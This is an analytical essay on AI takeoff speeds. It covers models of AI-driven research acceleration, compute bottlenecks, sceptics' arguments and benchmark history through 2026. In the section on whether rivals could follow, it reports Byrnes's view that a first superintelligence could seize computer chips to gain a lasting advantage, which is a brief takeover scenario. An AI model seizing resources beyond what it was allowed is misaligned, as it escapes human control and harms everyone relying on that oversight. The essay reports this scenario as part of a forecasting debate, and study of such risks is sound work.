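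Byrnes expects recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to be low from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence, so he thinks the leap would happen even if nobody put in more effort. He contrasts this with the view of people who expect language models to improve explosively, who think recalcitrance is high and rising but optimisation power will rise even faster as AI takes over the research.

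The equation is nearly true by definition, and nobody can measure recalcitrance before trying to improve the system. It also doesn't imply that a fall in recalcitrance will last. If the idea in the example added only 30 points before the old difficulty returned, the leader would gain them in 73 days and then go back to 15 points a year. Its lead would be 27 points, or nearly two years, but would stop growing. Competition also makes a large fall less likely because, as Christiano argues, many teams looking for easy improvements tend to find them early.

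### Whether rivals could follow

Yudkowsky argues that a lead grows when the leader's advances don't reach anyone else. Humans kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees because human genes never entered the chimpanzee population. Countries, by contrast, can borrow from one another. In his example, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had produced.

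He thinks one AI project could pull away, as early humans did, if there were few leading projects, they kept their research secret and their designs were too different to share improvements. A project seven days ahead might then gain a large technological lead and be able to shut down or restrict its competitors. If the gains were fast enough, the other conditions would hardly matter, because a rival would be unlikely to find the same trick in the five seconds its discoverer took to win with it.

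Leading labs today are few and keep many of their methods secret, but most build large language models, so an improvement found by one could probably help the others. Open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing their advances, and by 2013 this had already shifted Yudkowsky significantly towards accepting that many AIs might advance together.

Byrnes's scenario needs little hardware, which would also help followers. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known. The discoverer's lead would depend on keeping the method secret, or on using the system to gain a lasting advantage before anyone copied it. Byrnes considers a lasting advantage quite possible, since the first superintelligence could seize computer chips and use them to seize more.

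If the view is right, a system announced as AGI after such a leap will be far ahead of rival models and will do work that they can't do at any price. Rivals' current models will be a poor guide to how quickly those labs could catch up. A lab two points behind on today's benchmarks could take years if it lacks the key idea, while a lab far behind could catch up in weeks if it learns that idea. The discoverer might not be one of today's leading labs.

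GPT-6 Astra, with its lead of less than two months in September 2026, doesn't fit this description. This is consistent with Byrnes's prediction that AI companies would use the term "AGI" until it became meaningless marketing. He thinks the system he has in mind will probably become superintelligent before anyone offers it as a product, in which case customers may have no announcement to react to.

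## The case for rapid acceleration once AI does AI research

Some researchers don't expect AGI to depend on a missing idea or arrive in a sudden jump, but still think progress could soon leave rival models far behind. They expect AI to improve step by step until it does most of the work of AI research, after which the steps would come much faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope may be continuous but you would still descend terrifyingly fast.

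Yudkowsky also expects a feedback loop, but the people cited in this section try to calculate its strength from data. Their answers on whether it is strong enough for rapid acceleration range from "probably" to "not yet".

### How the loop works

AI labs make progress by using more computing power and by improving their software, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else apart from the chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine that the supply of chips stops growing. Better software would still give a lab more AI research labour, because the same chips could run more copies of its AI, or smarter ones, and that labour would improve the software further. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe two further loops, in which AI improves chip technology and expands chip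 production. Those loops depend on factories, so most of the argument is about software.

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether the loop can overcome this depends on the returns to software research, $r$, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research at a lab, so doubling the software also doubles the workforce. If $r$ is 1.3, each doubling of the software takes $2^{1/1.3} \approx 1.70$ times as much work as the one before. The workforce is twice as large, so it finishes in 85% of the time. If $r$ is 0.7, the work grows 2.69-fold and the same doubled workforce needs 35% longer. In general,

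$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

which is below 1 only if $r$ is above 1. If the first doubling takes 100 days, three rounds go like this:

| Doubling of software | Days if $r$ = 0.7 | Days if $r$ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 135 | 85 |
| Third | 181 | 73 |
| All three | 416 | 258 |

This modest difference compounds. The tenth doubling would take almost four years at the lower value and 24 days at the higher one. If $r$ stayed at 1.3 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 677 days. That is impossible, so $r$ has to fall at some point.

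The two cases would also diverge more slowly than in the example, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and extra thinking achieves less if the number of experiments stays the same. Davidson and Houlden allow for both by multiplying the exponent by a factor $p$, which is 0.3 under their median assumptions. The third doubling then takes about 120 days at the lower value of $r$ and 91 at the higher one.

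### From useful AI to AGI

AI will do part of the research long before it does all of it. Tom Davidson modelled this period in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year. AI at the 20% level could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

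Davidson measures the distance in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the software that uses it. His best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% system, or four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. In a simple version of the model where AI doesn't help with research, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year:

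$$\frac{4 \text{ orders of magnitude}}{0.5 \text{ per year}} = 8 \text{ years}$$

Modelling investment more carefully raises this estimate to about 12 years. Adding feedback loops, in which AI speeds up software research, chip research and the wider economy, then cuts it to five.

When Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was 2.9 years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Part of the drop from five years comes from the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work. His personal estimate has a median of three years but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years, because the model leaves out some kinds of jump and the delays in deploying new systems. He expects the next stage, from AGI to AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, to take less than a year.

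The report is weak evidence against a sudden leap because it assumes that capabilities rise continuously with research effort, and that enough computing power would have produced AGI with the methods of 2020. Byrnes, who thinks a basic learning algorithm is missing, rejects the second assumption. The model does show that getting from very useful AI to AGI in three years requires no leap.

### After full automation

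Davidson and Houlden, in a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, start where the 2023 model ends. In their scenario, an AI company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, but they expect a much smaller increase in the speed of progress. In their simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden settle on a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

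Their estimate of $r$ starts with a measurement from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. They then adjust that figure five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | $r$ after it |
|---|---|
| (Starting value from computer vision) | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Labs also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
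| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware, with new easy gains to find on it | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is just above the threshold, and it depends as much on judgement as on data. If the last adjustment had been 0.8 instead of 0.5, $r$ would have been 0.9 and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden account for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up.

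How far the acceleration could go depends on how much the software can still improve. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps $10^{24}$ operations. If training the first fully automated researcher takes $10^{28}$, AI could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Human learning may also be far from the limit, since people take in little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to their work. Davidson and Houlden estimate that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in total, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates, though they admit that much of this is guesswork. In the model, $r$ falls steadily as software approaches the limit and reaches zero there.

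They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Three years separated GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The scenario holds the number of chips fixed, which makes these estimates conservative, but it also assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe or legal.

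If $r$ is below 1, acceleration can't sustain itself, but rivals could still fall behind during a long burst of fast progress. For example, suppose a lab's software used to double every three months and now doubles eight times as fast. With $r$ constant at 0.7 and $p$ at 0.3, progress slows from then on, but it takes 23 doublings and more than two years to return to its old pace.

### Is the loop strong enough?

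Davidson and Houlden count a smarter AI as equivalent to some number of extra copies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that if quantity could always replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improved, the speed at which people did the remaining tasks would limit progress. The same chips would have to cover more and more tasks if only capability improved. Each needs returns above 1 for progress to accelerate by itself, and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. AI never has to take over the last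 research task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both 95% intervals extend well below 1. Progress takes off in 49% of the simulations. That figure mostly reflects ignorance about how fast efficiency is improving, where existing estimates differ by a factor of ten, so it isn't a finding that the odds are even.

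 No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress takes off, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop already sustains itself. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those points would have to roughly double research effort in return, and the authors put the threshold at 15% more research productivity per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, while its engineers came to report a fourfold gain in their own productivity:

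$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

A fourfold gain in researcher productivity over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make researchers about nine times as productive.

But this is an average, and the effect has been growing. GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4 helped researchers far more than GPT-2's improvements over GPT-1 did, so the latest points may be worth more than 9% each. The result is also compatible with Davidson and Houlden's, because they estimate what happens once AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate what happens when it does some.

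### Can researchers replace computing power?

Testing an idea in AI research often means training a model, which takes chips. A million AI researchers who shared today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. In the Forethought research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that software progress could accelerate by itself.

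Economists express the objection with a formula for research output $F$, given computing power $C$ and labour $L$. If both count equally and start at 1, it is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is negative, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can raise output. With $\rho = -0.2$ and unlimited labour, the second term falls to zero and output stops at $2^5 = 32$ times its starting level. The same note gives a ceiling of about 30 for that value, even with an unlimited supply of godlike AIs.

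A ceiling of 32 would stop runaway growth, but it would not reassure a rival much. With the 900-fold increase in labour from Davidson and Houlden's scenario, this formula implies that research becomes about ten times as productive, slightly more than their median speed-up. The bottleneck would have to be much tighter to prevent a burst of that size.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how tight the compute bottleneck is. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, which let them see how far the labs shifted from people to chips. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if one input can readily replace the other and 0 if the two only work in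 fixed proportions.

Their basic model gives 2.58, which means that researchers can readily replace chips. Their other model counts the experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best models. Those experiments have become more expensive because the best models have grown so much. This model gives −0.10, which is an impossible value but statistically indistinguishable from zero. It implies that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

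The data don't show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI, that only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second result.

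People who doubt the bottleneck reply that good researchers get more from each experiment. If they can learn from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. Whitfill and Wu accept this but point out that a fixed advantage doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

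Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps if researchers can keep learning from models of a given ability. It doesn't help if they must always test ideas on something close to their best model, because the same improvements let that model grow too.

Davidson and Houlden reply that software has kept improving even though the number of experiments near the size of labs' largest training runs hasn't grown, because those runs have grown enormously along with labs' computing power. They also cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. These are reasons to doubt the most pessimistic estimate, though nobody in those interviews had worked with hundreds of AI colleagues competing for the same chips.

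Limited computing power could also hold progress back because some algorithms, as Cunningham and colleagues describe, work well only in very large training runs. A lab with a fixed number of chips could discover such algorithms and be unable to benefit from them. Progress can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. If two necessary steps each use one unit of computing power and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so the whole process becomes less than twice as efficient.

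Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise. A lab could give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more chips and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step: asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

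### What happens to a three-month lead

Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another, and its AI becomes good enough to double the pace of its research. The other lab continues at the old pace until it reaches the same threshold three months later, then doubles its pace too. The table measures progress from that threshold, in months of research at the old pace.

| Months after the leader's threshold | Leader | Follower | Capability gap |
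|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The capability gap has doubled, but the follower is still three months behind, since it reaches level 6 in month 6 and the leader reached it in month 3. If the normal pace is 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling that pace would widen a three-month lead from just under 4 points to 7.5.

If progress keeps accelerating, the leader's advantage in software efficiency keeps growing even when a follower stays the same number of days behind. In the earlier example, $r$ is 1.3 and the first doubling takes 100 days. If a follower starts on the same path 90 days after the leader, the leader's software is 1.9 times as efficient as the follower's on day 90 and 29 times as efficient on day 600.

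Secrecy could lengthen the lag by slowing the follower. At three-quarters of its old pace, the follower would need four months to reach the threshold, and the gap by then would be eight months of normal progress.

The leader could also use its lead to get more computing power. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted by Whitfill and Wu). Buying chips matters even more if extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of them, but in that case a follower that already had more chips than the leader would also benefit.

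The gap between the leading lab and its rivals may be wider in some kinds of work than in others. Cunningham and colleagues think that self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in work that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. A rival's model could become obsolete for writing software while remaining a reasonable choice for work that is harder to check.

A slowdown would shrink the gap again. If the leader runs out of improvements or runs short of chips, the follower keeps improving and reaches the same level three months later, unless the leader has used the time to gain another advantage.

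The leader can also shorten the lag by selling its new model. If the follower can use that model for its own research from the first day, both labs double their pace at the same time. The gap stays at three months of normal progress, but the follower now covers it in six weeks.

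## The case that AGI is distant or is not a single threshold

The arguments so far mostly assume that a lab could reach AGI in the foreseeable future and would know when it had. Some sceptics think that today's methods lack something essential and that AGI is therefore a long way off, whatever the labs announce. Others accept that AI may keep improving quickly but think no particular level of ability changes everything, so a lab would have nothing definite to announce.

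A person can hold either view without the other. Hassabis agrees that important abilities are missing, but he expects AGI within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say it isn't crazy to call OpenAI's o3 model AGI, but they don't think much follows from it.

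### Twenty hours of driving practice

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with two other pioneers of deep learning, has for years compared AI systems with teenagers learning to drive. A teenager can learn in about 20 hours, while the best driving systems needed millions or billions of labelled examples and still drove less reliably, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). NDTV (2026) reports that when Elon Musk welcomed the world to the "Singularity" in November 2026, LeCun replied that we still don't have "level-5" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person can. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training.

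LeCun's explanation is that people and animals have a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets them predict what an action will do before they try it. A learner driver doesn't have to crash to find out what happens when a car takes a bend too fast. Language models learn mainly from text, and he argues that most human knowledge isn't in language. In 2024 he called these models "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to human-level intelligence, as Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* reported.

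One objection to LeCun's driving example is that the teenager has already had 17 years of training, or about 100,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day. This greatly narrows the gap, but LeCun speaks of billions of hours of driving data, and even one billion is 10,000 times as much. Another objection is that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, which is true but a lower standard than driving anywhere.

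It is less clear that language models lack a world model. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who points to Othello-GPT. Researchers trained this model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, yet it seems to have learned to represent the board. A system could also be very bad at driving and still be AGI by most of the definitions above, which cover only cognitive work.

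LeCun now sounds less dismissive of language models. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that in June he described better language models as one possible path, though "kind of a slow way", which is a much weaker claim than calling them a dead end. He left Meta in late 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build systems around world models.

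### Learning on the job

LeCun's other complaint is that AI models stop learning when their training ends. With good documentation and some help, a model may work out how to use a software library released after its training, but the experience doesn't change the model, so the next user has to provide the same help. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes learning as "outsourced" to the human experts who collect new data and train a replacement. Children switch between watching others and trying things themselves without anyone having to design the switch. The paper proposes a system with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that chooses between them.

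Hassabis gave a similar list in an April 2026 interview, naming continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide. AI assistants still lose track of details in long tasks, and models that can solve hard mathematics problems still make basic logical mistakes. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) also listed memory and reasoning as missing, along with common sense and planning. He and Hassabis therefore disagree more about how long it will take to develop the missing abilities than about what they are.

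The research feedback loop is the best answer to the complaint about learning. If AI takes over the work of the experts who train new models, each model would still be fixed once trained, but the series of models would learn without much human help. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks models will soon be able to "automate all of AI research", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues put AI's help with research well below what the loop needs to sustain itself, which is a reason for caution.

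Every leading lab's models have these gaps, so no rival is behind because of them, but the first lab to close one might gain a lead. For example, a model that kept what it learned from each customer would improve with use, and a competitor would then need both the method and the accumulated experience to catch up.

### Errors that add up

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, argue that language models are unreliable on long tasks because they produce their output piece by piece and mistakes accumulate. LeCun's formula gives the chance that an output of $n$ steps contains no error if each step has a probability $e$ of going wrong:

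$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

A model that averages one error per thousand steps gets through 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, 1,000 steps 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps 0.0045% of the time.

A result from 20 November 2026 is hard to reconcile with this. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Their proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that checks every logical step. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* (Singal, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library have "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Even at one error per million lines, the formula would give a proof of that length about one chance in 24 million of being correct.

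The formula wrongly assumes that nothing catches the model's mistakes. Lean rejects a faulty step, and the model can try again. So errors don't have to accumulate on a long task if something can check the work along the way.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge guided the work for months and that it relied on a library of more than two million lines of existing formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a spectacular result that didn't carry over to much else, and says current AI still isn't trustworthy enough for many uses.

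The comparison with Deep Blue seems too harsh, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general language model. Marcus also gives Alpöge more credit than Alpöge claims. Alpöge says in his announcement, which Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he found the line of attack but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Yudkowsky, whom Zvi also quotes, gives the strongest reply to Marcus. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", which includes improving AI. If he is right, AI could speed up its own development even if it remains unreliable at work that is hard to check.

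The proof also undermines an older worry, which Dupoux and colleagues list among common concerns about language models, that they can't learn anything beyond what people already know. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the result doesn't meet Hassabis's requirement that AI also invent hypotheses, and it has brought little understanding so far. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł complained that it doesn't answer "why?" The result didn't show much autonomy either. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), which lists other striking results from the same month, notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

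### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In December 2024 Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, set at three levels.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn a new video game within minutes or hours |
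| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The systems can be adapted to each task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does, so the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above about 91%.

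The bet sets a very demanding threshold. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he can win only if it completes at least one of the book, screenplay and discovery tasks with little or no human involvement. Hardly anyone can do those things, and a system could fail all three while matching most people at most cognitive work. The bet also excludes robotics, so it doesn't test LeCun's objection.

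The Riemann proof shows that AI can help write formal mathematics on an enormous scale, which makes one of the bet's tasks look achievable. That task is different, though, because it requires 20 successes out of 20 on papers from different areas of mathematics. The proof might be good enough to count as a Nobel-quality discovery, but Alpöge's months of guidance disqualify it under the bet.

Marcus has been right about short deadlines before. *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* records that in 2024 he rejected Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. In December 2025, even Hassabis still thought AGI might be five to ten years away.

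### Nothing to announce

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and it changed world politics almost immediately. They expect neither to be true of AGI. No level of ability stands out as the point at which a system becomes AGI, and a company's declaration that it has reached AGI gives businesses no reason to change their plans.

On this view, a technology changes the economy only when people put it to use, which requires developing products, training workers, reorganising companies and writing new rules. This took decades for electricity and computing. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year. As AI makes some tasks cheap, people will move to others, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" will change.

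Whether a system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI therefore depends as much on the world as on the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on patients, something Narayanan and Kapoor say we shouldn't do. No laboratory test could settle the question, and people could tell only in retrospect which system had been AGI. Brockman came close to agreeing when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him saying that in a couple of years people may look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time".

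They apply the same reasoning to competition between countries. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and they argue that secrets don't last because hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work in private companies. A lead of a few months matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and reject the idea of general intelligence. They argue that people seem general only because we don't notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but an ordinary computer program beats him easily. They would judge a system by how fast it learns new tasks, and they expect specialised systems to beat general ones at any given job. Hassabis replies that brains are extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder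 and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Much of this is a dispute about words, but if they are right about specialised systems, a rival's model for predicting protein structures could remain the best choice long after another lab had announced AGI.

### Superhuman and unreliable at once

AI systems with uneven abilities make a single AGI threshold hard to find. In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, who writes about how people use AI at work, suggested that o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were a form of "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman at enough tasks to change how people work, but so unreliable at others that it often took a human expert to know where to trust them.

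Seven months later, in another passage Willison quoted, he described Google's Gemini 3 as a "digital coworker" that still needed a manager to guide and check it. The person's job was moving from fixing the AI's mistakes to directing its work. Alpöge's collaboration with Claude looks similar, except that Claude was better than Alpöge at part of the work.

Jaggedness makes rival models harder to rank, as the comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5 Pro showed. A system announced as AGI could be well ahead of a competitor in one kind of work and behind it in another. Mollick doesn't think the AGI label is what matters. He told a critic in the comments on his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that AI was already good enough to have a serious impact over time even if it never improved.

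### Slow adoption and fast research

So far, the events of November 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI helped solve the most famous problem in mathematics, and Marcus reports that Anthropic's stock hardly moved in after-hours trading. But he was writing only two days after the announcement, and a share price already reflects what investors expect.

A more serious problem for their view is that AI research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. A hospital needs approval, training and new procedures before it can rely on an AI system, but an AI lab can use its newest model to write code and run experiments before the public knows the model exists. The labs' own work could therefore accelerate even if adoption took decades everywhere else.

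Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research has bottlenecks too, such as limited computing power and the need to collect data from the real world. They also suspect that researchers crowd into popular ideas and overlook better ones. But they concede that they could be wrong and that self-improving AI might have some sudden effects, so they want early-warning systems for it. They think the time to worry is when AI starts improving itself, which could be long before or long after anyone announces AGI.

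Slow adoption also protects rival models less than it protects existing ways of working. Introducing AI into a company for the first time may take years, but a company that already pays for one model can often switch to another within days. Narayanan and Kapoor advise testing the new model carefully, because a better benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better product. But if the new model proves much better at the company's own tasks, the old one could lose that customer quickly, even if neither model had yet had much effect on the wider economy.

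Both groups of sceptics would treat "AGI" in an announcement as a label and judge rival models by their test results. Marcus would expect the announced system to be strongest where a computer can check its answers and to need supervision elsewhere, much like its competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor would tell customers to compare the models on the work they need done. In LeCun's view, though, a lab that built a good world model could overtake every company that relies on language models, including the one that had announced AGI.

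## Whether past AI progress has come in jumps

Language models now have a long enough track record to compare with the views that AI progress is gradual or sudden. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from about 126 in March 2023 to about 167 in September 2026, mostly in small steps. On some individual tests, these models went from failing almost everything to passing almost everything over much shorter periods.

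### The index since GPT-4

Every score in this table except the last comes from the edition of the index that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. In another edition, GPT-4 scores 125.8.

| Record-holder | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
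| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 or 167, depending on the edition |

Progress sped up in 2024. In an analysis going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90%. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch's scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the size of the acceleration it found is too.

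GPT-6 Astra was in line with the faster trend. Epoch's straight line through the record-holders up to June 2026 reaches 165.3 on 3 September, the day the model was released, so the model scored at most two points above the line.

By early December the highest score on Epoch's site was 173. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places those two models at the top of the index. The same straight line reaches 168.8 on 3 December, and Epoch's 90% interval for the next record-holder runs from 165.2 to 175.0, so 173 is high but not very surprising. Some of the excess may come from Epoch's rescaling of the index.

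### The largest steps

The best candidate for a jump is the release of the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. They scored 135.8 and 136.6. The previous record was 130.0, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set 84 days (about 2.8 months) earlier, and models without this kind of reasoning were improving by about 6 points a year. AI Impacts' measure of a jump, converted to months, gives

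$$\frac{136.64-130}{6}\times 12-2.8\approx 10.5$$

for o1-mini. With o1-preview alone, the jump would have been a little under nine months.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as the earlier trend. The rate of 6 points a year comes from a line that includes some models released after o1-preview. Record scores rose by only about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at that rate o1-mini's jump would equal almost two years of progress. At 8 points a year, Epoch's other estimate for the earlier period, it would equal about seven months. The score for o1-mini is also uncertain. At 6 points a year, the ends of its 90% interval correspond to jumps of about 3 and 13 months.

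The full version of o1 added another 6 points in December 2024. Together, the two releases gained about 19 months on the old rate. But if forecasters had switched after the September release to the new rate of 14 points a year, o1 gained only two months.

| Release | Points above the old record | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.6 | 10.5 at the old rate |
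| o1, December 2024 | 6.0 | 8.9 at the old rate, 2.0 at the new one |
| o3, April 2025 | 2.4 | 1.6 at the new rate |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 3.2 | 1.1 at the new rate |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2 | At most 1.7 at the new rate |

None of these comes close to the ten years that AI Impacts required for a jump to count in its historical study. But the arrival of reasoning models fits Gwern's description of a smooth trend as a series of inventions, each with its own burst of progress. It also suggests that one such invention can move progress forward by probably between a few months and two years. Models without reasoning didn't pass o1-mini's score until OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

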